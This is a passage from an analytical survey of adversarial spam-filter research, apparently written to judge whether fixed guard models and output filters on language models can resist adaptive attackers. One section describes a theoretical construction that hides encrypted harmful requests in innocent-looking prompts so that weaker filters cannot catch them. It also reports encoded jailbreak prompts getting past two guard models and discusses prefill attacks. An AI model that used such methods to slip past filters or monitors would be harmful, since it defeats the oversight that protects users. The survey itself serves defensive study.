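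The assumption that the attacker can submit any item holds for an open guard model but not for a response filter on a hosted service, where the model writes the text that the filter scores. Since the model draws its words at random, the same request may produce a response that passes the filter once and one that is blocked the next time. Lowd and Meek left such noisy verdicts as an open problem. They also asked whether knowledge that defeats a filter would still be useful after the filter's owners retrain it. Against a static filter, that knowledge stays fully useful, so an attacker can spread the effort of a long search over every later use.

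### Filters that commit first

A deployed filter's rule is fixed before the attacker responds. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictive models that influence the data they are later applied to, gives the example of a company that sets its production before its competitors do. The leader, who moves first, has reason to work out the followers' responses in advance.

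Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied this idea to spam. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make few errors on past messages x_i, with a penalty on large weights. Their method looks for weights that make few errors on the messages as senders would rewrite them after seeing w:

minimise over w: Σ loss(w, x_i′) + penalty(w)

where each x_i′ is the sender's best reply. The sender chooses it to minimise the risk of being blocked plus λ times the squared distance between x_i′ and x_i. The number λ is thus the attacker's cost of alteration.

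One optimisation problem is now nested inside another. This is called bilevel optimisation, and it is NP-hard even when every formula is linear. Brückner and Scheffer made it manageable by assuming that the sender's loss is smooth and convex and that a message can take any position in feature space. The sender's best reply is then to shift each message along the direction of w, so only the distance has to be calculated. Substituting that shift into the filter's problem leaves a single optimisation problem, for which standard software can find a locally best solution.

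When the penalty λ for altering messages is very large, senders leave their messages unchanged and the method adds nothing to ordinary training. Even with a moderate λ, the gain can be modest. If the sender's loss is linear, the game reduces to a known variant of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps a margin between the two classes. The variant keeps a wider margin on the spam side.

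Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 messages from the oldest part of each of four email collections, then tested them on later mail. Their best version did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against their earlier game, in which both sides move at the same time, it did significantly better in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, so most of the benefit came from modelling an adversary rather than from the order of moves. On a collection that covered only a few months of 2007, most methods did about equally well, which Brückner and Scheffer attribute to the mail having hardly changed. The advantage also shrank as the training sets grew.

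The results show that the predicted alterations resembled how spam changed over the years. The senders of this recorded mail had never encountered the filters in the test, so the results do not measure what a spammer could achieve by studying one of them.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, dropped the convexity assumption. In their model, an attacker with several equally good replies chooses the one that hurts the filter most. They trained their filter on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007. It was generally worse than an ordinarily trained filter on mail up to 2001, and did better only in later years, when the mail had changed enough to resemble the predicted attack. The filter did best when the invented spam in its training data came to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam,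 and at 25% it did worst in every year but one.

Such a model can also give the attacker unrealistic freedom to alter emails. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a string of meaningless letters served the modelled attacker's objective better than a reworded scam that kept its message. The paper therefore requires each altered email to stay close in meaning to the original, measured by the similarity of numerical representations from BERT, a neural language model. Filters trained against the loosest of three limits consistently did worst. The limit is a crude version of a penalty for altering an email, since changes within it carry no penalty and changes beyond it are impossible, but even this improved on a model that ignored the loss of meaning.

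BERT brings this work closer to a neural filter, although the classifier applied to its output is still linear. The modelled attacker changes that output directly, possibly to values that no text would produce. For the same reason, real language violates Brückner and Scheffer's assumption that messages can take any values. Recent work on solving these games faster, such as *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), still assumes a linear predictor with squared error. None of these results guarantees an optimal filter when training adjusts every layer of a guard model.

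The Stackelberg game weakens one argument for the prediction, that a filter fails because it is static. In this game, the designer commits to a filter that never changes after release, but it is the best choice given how attackers will respond. How much the filter misses depends on how easily attackers can alter their items and how well the designer estimated this. Providers have an advantage over designers of spam filters because they can run their own model on prefilled requests and train the filter on what it writes.

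### What a weaker filter cannot detect

The results so far concern what attackers can find out and what designers can anticipate. Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and four colleagues studied whether a filter has enough computing power to recognise a harmful prompt. They published their paper as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) and later revised it as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

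Their main theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. For each such source, there exist a language model and a method of writing adversarial prompts such that the model answers a harmful request concealed in each prompt, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. The filter must let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

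The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996, are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the standard version, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes p and q. The maker knows p and q, and so can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p−1)(q−1). With the toy values p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 20, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With very large primes, nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the solver.

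Ball and colleagues hide a puzzle in ordinary language by using the random numbers that determine which token a language model writes next. They devised a way of drawing tokens that lets a reader with the same language model recover those numbers from the finished text. The attacker replaces the random numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted request. Both look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks like an innocent one. The model in the theorem recovers both from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it, which the filter does not have time to do.

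Unlike the theorems on linear filters, this one covers neural filters that read natural language, if they are weak enough. Its condition on the model is the doubtful one. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, explains that the theorem replaces an honest model with a malicious one, a wrapper that searches its prompts for puzzles. The theorem does not show that attackers can already break an honestly trained model. Ball and colleagues emphasise that the attacker and the model need not share a secret, so any user could trigger the behaviour. Somebody must still have built the decoding routine into the model.

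Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to impose a filter on models it cannot inspect, and such a filter has to work for all of them. This argument is strong for a regulator who distrusts a developer, but much weaker for a provider that filters its own model against its customers. The 2025 version also proves that if the model cooperates with the attacker using a secret or public key, they can defeat every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one stronger than the model.

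It is also hard to tell which real filters are weak enough for the theorem to apply. It covers filters whose running time stays below t raised to some fixed power less than one. If that power were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters that took fewer than a thousand. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters and that leading models are much larger. But a difference in parameters is not the same as a difference in sequential steps, and the theorem gives no figure for an actual pair of models. It also does not rule out a filter as strong as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an operator with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, but would then have to make the filter itself safe.

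The theorem on output filters is more relevant to prefilled outputs, because its filter reads the prompt and the answer together. Filtering can be hard even when the filter has more computing power than the model, because harm is defined by a measure that can take far longer to compute than the time the filter has. In the proof, an answer is harmful if it conceals a puzzle with a harmful solution. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

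A prefill that leads a model to write harmful instructions in plain words produces text that is easy for a filter to detect, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a prompt-response filter to miss it. The theorem becomes relevant only if the attacker also gets the model to disguise the answer in a way that the attacker can undo and the filter cannot. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary models do this reliably and how much accuracy they lose. Because the theorem is an existence proof, it doesn't establish how often an attacker would succeed or what resources an attempt would take.

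In a small experiment, Ball and colleagues tested two guard models, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let 34% of them through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts so that reading them took an extra step, Llama Guard let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding. ShieldGemma's rate changed much less, to between 78% and 92%. A guard model could learn to undo simple encodings, so these figures show gaps in two small filters rather than the theorem's limit, which no amount of training would remove.

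Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) build on this work in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that safety training makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible, so a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times must let some harm through. Their filters sampled up to 64 answers and returned the one that looked safest. For a small Llama model, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% with one sample to 28% with 16, but only to 26% with 64. For the largest model in the comparison, it fell from 24% to 12% to 9% at the same sample sizes.

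This is weak evidence about guard models. The main filters and the test for harm both scored answers by keywords, as Dutt and colleagues acknowledge. The theoretical floor on harm also holds only if the filter must return one of the model's answers. A filter that can refuse instead can reduce harm to zero by refusing everything, so the limit is how many harmless requests it may block.

All the theorems in the 2026 version concern filters outside the model, including a third theorem on filters that can rewrite prompts as well as reject them. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guards for lacking access to the model's internal states and proposes detecting harm from those states instead, which a provider can do with its own models. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the model has to decrypt the hidden request before answering it, so a monitor with access to that computation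 would not have to solve the puzzle again.

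## Experiments on spam filters

The theory explains why a spammer who knows a fixed filter should be able to get past it, but not how many changes this takes on real mail. Dalvi and colleagues measured this by running their model spammer against naive Bayes filters trained on two public email collections. The larger one, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list received. They split it into ten parts and tested each part with a filter trained on the other nine.

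### Twenty words

The model spammer gained 20 units for every spam message that passed the filter and nothing for a blocked one. In the first scenario, the spammer lost one unit for each added word, so 20 words used up the gain. In the second, the loss depended on the word's length, and 200 characters used up the gain. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and lost one unit per replacement. The filter's designer lost one unit for each missed spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each blocked legitimate one.

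| Filter and attack | Missed spam (penalty 10) | Blocked legitimate mail (penalty 10) | Missed spam (penalty 1,000) | Blocked legitimate mail (penalty 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no attack | 94 | 2 | 165 | 1 |
| Plain, words added | 481 | 2 | 481 | 1 |
| Adversary-aware, words added | 93 | 0 | 164 | 0 |
| Plain, words priced by length | 477 | 2 | 477 | 1 |
| Adversary-aware, words priced by length | 94 | 0 | 165 | 0 |
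| Plain, synonyms swapped | 408 | 2 | 414 | 1 |
| Adversary-aware, synonyms swapped | 164 | 1 | 229 | 0 |

At the lowest penalty, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of 481 spam messages without an attack and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The adversary-aware filter, which corrects for the changes a spammer is expected to make, missed 93 under the same attack, about as many as the plain filter missed without one. Synonym substitution was a weaker attack on the plain filter, which missed 408 messages, but the correction prevented a smaller share of the extra misses, and the adversary-aware filter missed 164 messages, or 34% of the spam.

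An average score can hide a failure this complete. The counts in the table, scored with the designer's gains and losses at the lowest penalty, give the plain filter an average utility per message of 0.93 before the attack and 0.66 after it, out of a maximum of 1. The average stayed that high because five-sixths of the mail was legitimate and the filter still let nearly all of it through. If one exchange in ten thousand on a chat service were harmful, a filter that missed every harmful exchange would barely lower such an average.

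The adversary-aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because it passes mail that looks like uncamouflaged spam. The experiment did not include a spammer who exploits this weakness, so the figures of 93 and 164 apply only to spammers who do not know about the correction.

The plain filter would fail even without such ignorance, but its failure depends on how many words the spammer can add. Dalvi and colleagues chose the gain of 20 units and never varied it, so the results do not show how many messages would have passed if spammers could add only three words. The choice of mail may also have helped the spammer, because technical terms from linguistics rarely occur in spam and adding them sharply lowers a naive Bayes score.

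### Why the repeated game did not settle

Dalvi and colleagues also had a spammer and a filter take turns adapting to each other on Ling-Spam, where the spammer could add words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and worked out the best camouflage against that model. The filter then adjusted to the new camouflage. The filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average utility kept alternating between two values.

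Suppose "syntax" is one of the most innocent-looking words. Spammers add it to their messages, so the model trained on that round's mail no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. In the next round, the spammers switch to other words. "Syntax" again occurs almost only in legitimate mail, so the next model restores its old weight and the spammers return to it.

The cycle arises because each new model learns only from the latest round. A filter that kept examples from earlier rounds would have evidence that spammers had used "syntax" before. A provider that retrains a filter only on recent attacks could likewise make an abandoned trick work again.

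### Attacks by spammers who do not know the filter

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer had full knowledge of the original filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), dropped that assumption. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of that month.

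Lowd and Meek tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up feature weights and compare the sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each weight from the frequency of one feature, while the maximum entropy filter learns the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate messages, a rate they acknowledged sounds excessive and attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. The filters were easier to beat in a brief trial at 5%, so a mail service that tolerates even fewer false positives would probably be more exposed than the filters in the main experiments.

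They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already adding random words. Adding the most common English words worked, but it took at least 845 of them. Words that were far more frequent in ordinary English than in spam worked much better. It took 112 of these words from a list based on Reuters news articles to get past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 from a list based on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to get past the maximum entropy filter.

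Those two figures are the best results from four lists. The Reuters list would have required 735 words against the maximum entropy filter, and the Usenet list 257 against naive Bayes. A spammer who gets no feedback cannot tell which list works best against the filter, so a typical attempt would need more words than those best results.

Spammers who can send test messages and see the filter's verdicts can find out which words help a message get through. Lowd and Meek simulated a short search, which collects any words that help, and a long one, which looks for the most helpful.

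| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list, no feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Short search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Long search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter, which was more accurate than naive Bayes, was harder to beat without feedback but easier to beat with it. It relies heavily on a few features. Its most innocent feature supplied 63% of the reduction in score that the median blocked message needed, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Spammers are unlikely to guess which features these are, but they can find them by testing. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

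A test on ordinary mail would therefore have favoured the filter that failed more easily against an attacker with feedback. The experiment also supports the condition that the attacker must know, or be able to learn, how the filter decides. Spammers without that knowledge had to add more than a hundred words to each message, but they could make up for most of what they didn't know with a few thousand test messages.

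How many test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting ten million emails past a filter, which adds 1% to the volume of mail. They thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only a thousand accounts, which would mean ten test messages per account. Against naive Bayes, the long search takes about 59,000 more test messages than the short one and makes each spam message 30 words shorter. That is worthwhile only if longer messages put the spammer at a disadvantage, which the experiment did not measure.

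### Retraining on attacked mail

Lowd and Meek tried retraining the filters on spam altered to evade them. They split their 10,000 test messages into two halves and added words to each spam message in the first half, one at a time from a list of 1,000, until it passed the filter or had received 100 words. They then retrained both filters on the original data plus several copies of this half, so that the 500,000 older messages did not outweigh it. They used the second half to compare the old and new filters.

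Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when attacked with words from the short search and 87% less with words from the long search. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less in both cases. After retraining, both filters blocked attacked spam about as well as they had blocked ordinary spam at the start, with a maximum remaining loss of 0.15%. They also blocked slightly more unaltered spam than before.

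Retrained filters of the same type stopped the attack that had defeated the old ones, so counting words was not itself the fault. This strongly suggests that the attack depends on the filter staying fixed, but the experiment did not let the spammer search again against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek assumed that a mail service could retrain faster than spammers could find new words, and admitted that this was partly a hope.

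Retraining also requires someone to identify the attacked messages that got through. Hotmail had volunteers who labelled their own mail, and people who receive spam usually have no reason to protect the sender. On a chat service, the person who receives a harmful answer often tried to get it and will not report it. A provider would have to find such answers another way before training a filter on them.

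### Filters trained against a modelled evader

Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, computer scientists then at Vanderbilt University, thought repeatedly retraining a filter was a weak solution because spammers can evade it quickly and labelling new mail is expensive. They proposed training the filter against a simulated spammer before releasing it.

The quality of such training depends on how it measures the simulated spammer's effort. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik criticised the usual method of counting each changed feature. Under that method, replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, one word removed and one added, although the message hardly differs. When they treated such substitutions as smaller changes, the measured effort of evading filters trained on emails from the energy company Enron fell substantially. A designer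 who uses the older method will therefore overestimate the effort a spammer needs.

Using fewer features, a standard precaution against overfitting, also made evasion easier. When a filter counts only a few words, a spammer has more uncounted substitutes to choose from. The filter needed more features to reach its lowest error when a spammer was present than when nobody interfered.

Li and Vorobeychik then searched for the linear filter with the lowest error after every simulated spammer had responded to it. This filter outperformed an ordinary support vector machine and two of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters in every case they tried. But in the main comparisons the simulated spammers could send only five or ten queries, compared with thousands in Lowd and Meek's searches.

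The exact method could handle only a few dozen features. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, therefore added a simpler procedure that works with any type of classifier:

1. Train a filter on the available mail.
2. For each spam message, compute the simulated spammer's best way past that filter.
3. Add these altered messages to the training data, keep all the earlier ones, and train again.
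4. Stop when the spammer produces no message that is not already in the data.

The procedure usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. When it stopped, the training data contained the spammer's best response to the final filter, so the error that training minimised was at least as large as the error under attack. This guarantee covers only the training mail, and it fails if real spammers find better alterations than the simulated spammer did. The procedure also kept earlier alterations, which prevented the forgetting that made the repeated game on Ling-Spam oscillate.

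In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) compared repeated retraining with the exact solution on Enron mail, using 30 yes-or-no features. Retraining did nearly as well as the exact solution, while an ordinary support vector machine was much more fragile. The retraining procedure also scaled to thousands of features.

Modelling the evader clearly beat ordinary training, but its advantage over plain retraining is less certain. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) state that neither periodic retraining on new mail nor a single round of training on simulated attacks makes a filter much more robust. Lowd and Meek's filters did recover after one round, but they were tested against the kind of attack that was in the new training data. Li and Vorobeychik were concerned with a spammer who responds to the retrained filter and can then find another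 way past it. The Enron comparison did not include a filter regularly retrained on real attacks, so it doesn't show which approach would do better in a working mail service.

Training against a modelled evader can also make a filter worse when nobody attacks. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) measured this on four email collections, using a game in which both sides choose at the same time. They scored filters by the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are spam, and is 1 for a perfect filter. On mail from an email provider, their game-based version of logistic regression scored 0.925 under the predicted attack, against 0.912 for the ordinary version. Without an attack it scored 0.924, against 0.957, so the loss without an attack was larger than the gain under one. On a collection of mailing-list messages, the game-based version gained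 0.018 under attack and lost only 0.003 without one.

In the same experiments, Brückner and colleagues tried to set a parameter for how much senders lose by altering their mail. They trained filters on the 2,000 oldest messages in each collection and checked the results on the next 2,000. The parameter made almost no difference on those messages but a large difference on later mail. They concluded that it is hard to estimate without labelled mail from the period in which the filter will operate, or other knowledge of the senders, so they chose fixed values instead. Even so, as in the Stackelberg experiments, the game-based filters usually beat ordinary ones on later mail. A filter can therefore benefit from a rough assumption about the sender's loss even when nobody can measure it in advance.

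### People in place of simulated spammers

In all of the experiments above, a program played the spammer or the researchers used recorded mail whose senders had never faced the filter. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) instead had 265 people try to beat a fixed naive Bayes filter. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant received a spam or phishing email and had 20 attempts to rewrite it so that it passed the filter while staying close to the original. Participants earned $1 to $5, depending on their best attempt.

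The filter blocked 77% of the attempts, although participants improved with practice. Amateurs with 20 attempts thus had much less success against a fixed word-counting filter than a program that knew every weight did. Participants did worse when the filter counted a larger share of the words in the original email, which agrees with Li and Vorobeychik's warning about filters that use few features. Substitutions of one or two characters made up more than 45% of the participants' changes and synonyms less than 3%, which does not match the synonym scenario from 2004.

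In a second version of the task, the filter reversed its verdict at random 10% of the time. Because the filter blocked most attempts, these reversals alone should have lowered the share of blocked attempts from 77% to about 72%. The share instead rose to 82%, so the unreliable feedback must have made it considerably harder for participants to learn what worked. Lowd and Meek had rejected random errors as a defense because spammers can send more test messages and average out the noise. Both findings can be right, because a program that sends thousands of messages can average out far more noise than a person with 20 attempts. A mail service that reversed 10% of its verdicts would also block about one legitimate message in ten.

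Ke and colleagues based participants' scores on how many of the filter's features they changed, as a stand-in for the damage to the email's purpose, and some tasks did not penalize substitutions. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that adding 20 words or swapping in 20 synonyms left a message as valuable as the original, minus a fixed penalty per change. Lowd and Meek counted added words without estimating their effect on readers. None of these researchers sent altered spam to potential customers and counted the sales. Their experiments show that a spammer can get past a fixed word-counting filter with few changes, but a message full of misspellings or unrelated words may persuade fewer people to buy. The count of 481 messages that passed naive Bayes could therefore overstate what the spammer gained.

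## The record of spam filtering in use

Archives of old spam let researchers run a filter on mail that spammers sent years after the filter's release. The largest test of this kind used SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter with several hundred hand-written rules. A typical rule matches a known trick, such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra". Each match adds to the message's score, and the filter usually marks a message as spam when its score reaches 5.

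### Old filters on later spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. They switched off the rules that consult outside sources such as blacklists, because they could not recover all the old lists. The remaining rules were close to a static text filter.

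The new rules in each release matched the most spam around the year it came out and less afterward. The 2009 release was the only exception, probably because spammers had not had time to react to it. Calais Guerra and colleagues also checked which of the six releases matched the most rules in each message. The January 2007 release matched the most in more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but in less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Part of that drop reflects competition from the better 2009 release, so it overstates how much the older one had weakened.

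Detection rates are easier to interpret. The study sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. The last row below is an average weighted by group size.

| Share of the archive | Caught by 2002 release | Caught by 2005 release | Caught by 2007 release | Caught by 2009 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 57% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| 36% | 7% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| 12% | 18% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
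| 11% | 17% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All | 30% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

The 2002 rules would have caught less than a third of the archive. A complete installation would have caught more, because the threshold of 5 is meant for scores that also include blacklist results. The 87% for the 2009 release also doesn't predict how well it would catch new spam, because its developers had already seen most of the archive.

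The largest group is what the researchers call "classical" spam, in which product names are probably undisguised. Even the 2002 release caught more than half of this spam, which still made up about 20% of all spam at the end of the period. Many spammers evidently did not adapt, perhaps because they relied on old mailing software. An average over all spam therefore understates how badly an old filter does against spammers who adapt.

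The 2009 release caught none of the spam in the smallest group. Most of that spam dates from before 2002, and the developers seem to have stopped covering it once it became rare. By 2010 its share was rising slightly again. The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game similarly lost its ability to detect old tricks.

Results for filters that learn from examples are more mixed. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained each filter on one year's spam and tested it on other years between 2000 and 2016. The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001 and never recovered. The filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 stayed fairly accurate throughout.

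Both results are hard to generalise. The archive held little spam from 2000, so the first filter may have failed because it had too few examples. The legitimate mail in every test came from Enron, and the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs that a message was legitimate. A filter could therefore do well by recognising Enron's office mail, which never changed between tests. A filter left unchanged in a real mail service from 2005 to 2015 would have had to handle new kinds of legitimate mail as well as new spam.

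### Evasion and drift

A filter can lose accuracy even if no spammer is trying to evade it, because the products, languages and software behind spam also change. In the Oregon data, "Viagra", "free" and "money" were among the strongest signs of spam in 2000 and 2001. By 2015 and 2016, the strongest signs included "ru", the ending of Russian web addresses, and "shift_jis", a way of encoding Japanese text. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda interpreted the new encodings as an attempt to evade filters, but conceded that the age of the Enron mail might explain them. More spam in Japanese would also have made "shift_jis" a stronger sign of spam.

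Techniques useful only for evasion are better evidence. One used HTML, the formatting code of web pages, to disguise words from filters while leaving them readable on screen. It became common in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against it in June 2004, and thought this supported an earlier suggestion that filters had driven the technique out. But the decline began about six months earlier than those rules, so if a filter started it, it was a different filter.

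In 2006, Pu and Webb sorted SpamAssassin's tests by what happened to the spam techniques they detect. Irwin and Friedman (2008) repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages in *Spam Construction Trends*. They classed 51% of the tests as extinct, meaning that matches fell to almost nothing, compared with 48% in the original study. Tests for techniques that persisted despite detection made up 31% of the total, compared with 13% in the original. Irwin and Friedman warned against comparing the results directly because the two studies used different versions of SpamAssassin and different sorting methods. Their method also counted a test as extinct if it had hardly ever matched anything, which inflates the 51%.

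Some spam techniques became less common after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and others became more common. Invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. A spammer may have good reason to keep using a trick that one filter detects if many mail servers run a weaker filter or none.

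Even the sharp declines do not prove that spammers were reacting to the new rules. SpamAssassin's developers tended to add rules for a kind of spam once it exceeded about 10% of the total, and a technique that popular may be near its peak and about to decline anyway. Calais Guerra and colleagues report that Sullivan analyzed 2,500 messages in 2004 and concluded that spam changes slowly and that its volatility is a myth.

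The archives show that fixed text rules decayed over a few years, but not how much of the decay came from evasion rather than drift. The difference matters for the prediction about language models because occasional retraining can deal with drift but not with an attacker who keeps adapting. A filter on model output would also face drift without any attacker, for instance when the provider replaces the model.

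### What kept mail filtering useful

Email remained usable because large providers did not rely on fixed text rules. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and stops nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That comes to about 14 billion a day, close to the "nearly 15 billion" unwanted emails in Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023). For phishing alone, the latest figure is 100 million blocked attempts a day (Ramírez, 2026, *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*).

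Google published the 99.9% rate in 2023 and 2024, and repeated it for phishing and malware in 2025 in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective*. The system has evidently not collapsed, but misses could have doubled from 0.04% to 0.08% without changing a figure rounded in this way.

The rate also covers all unwanted mail, most of which comes from bulk senders who have not probed Gmail's filter. If Gmail blocks 15 billion messages a day and these are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million get through. Suppose spammers sent 1.5 million messages a day that they had first tested on their own Gmail accounts, and all of them got through. These would be only 0.01% of the total, so Gmail could block none of them and still report 99.9%.

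The figures depend partly on constant revision of the filters. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes a language model that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam. The model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Google could before, and blocks 20% more spam. Wen does not explain the baseline for the 20%, which cannot be all spam if Gmail was already stopping 99.9% of it. Wen also writes that attackers typically adjust and launch a second wave during the holiday season, and promises that Google will adjust too. Retraining of this kind stopped the attacks in Lowd and Meek's experiments, but it requires a steady supply of labelled mail.

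Users provide many of those labels for free when they press the "report spam" button. Filters can also work when labels are scarce. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers for blog spam that detects when its performance may be declining and retrains itself without human labels. The group stayed accurate with far fewer rounds of retraining than a fixed schedule would have required.

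Other defenses depend on the sender instead of the text. Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use three forms of authentication:

- SPF, a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.
- DKIM, a cryptographic signature showing that the domain's owner sent the message.
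- DMARC, an instruction from the domain's owner on what to do with mail that fails the other two checks.

Authentication ties each message to a domain, so users' complaints accumulate against whoever sent it. It does not show that a message is harmless, because a spammer can authenticate a domain bought for the purpose. Google tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, which is about 15 complaints a day for a sender of 5,000 daily messages. A domain with a bad record has more of its later mail marked as spam.

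A spammer could respond by buying a new domain, but volume limits make a new domain of little immediate use for a mailing of millions. Gmail sets quotas for each domain and IP address, and Google advises new senders to start small and increase slowly, since a sudden jump can lead to throttling or hurt the sender's reputation. In November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail began to increase temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks its rules.

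In terms of the 2004 game, these measures add features that a spammer cannot alter by choosing different words. Google does not publish how much each measure contributes, but *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provides outside evidence on blacklists. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and compared delivery to 10,879 domains before and after each sending computer appeared on a public blacklist. Most domains accepted a smaller share of the mail afterwards, although filters that had learned to recognise the messages may have caused some of the drop.

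Storm's software varied the text of every message to get past content filters, but only about one in 15,000 of its pharmacy advertisements reached the inboxes of the researchers' Gmail test accounts. None reached their Hotmail inboxes, largely because Hotmail refused delivery of most of Storm's mail. These results come from one campaign over a short period, but they show that maintained filters using several kinds of evidence withstood automatic rewording.

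### The costs that limited spammers

Kanich and colleagues also measured what the spam earned. They changed the links in Storm's emails to lead to their own copy of the pharmacy's website, which took no payment, and counted each visit to the purchase page as a sale. In 26 days, almost 350 million emails produced 28 sales worth $2,731.88, or one sale for every 12.5 million emails. The researchers cautioned strongly against applying this rate to other campaigns.

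Revenue came to about $8 per million emails, and the spammer probably had to give half of it to the pharmacy. Commercial spam services charged just under $80 per million, about 20 times the spammer's share. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam on their own behalf, and that profit margins might be thin enough for new defenses to hurt spammers.

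At these rates, ten million emails would bring in about $78. The 100,000 test messages that Lowd and Meek considered reasonable for a mailing of that size would cost about $8 at commercial prices. Searching for a filter's weaknesses was thus affordable in their example, but not negligible. Rewording cost almost nothing per message, because Storm's software did it automatically.

The most expensive thing for a spammer to replace was the bank that handled payments, which had nothing to do with email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed nearly a billion links from spam to the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica luxury goods and software. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That estimate assumes that all the shops in one sales programme used the same bank, an assumption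 that held with two minor exceptions.

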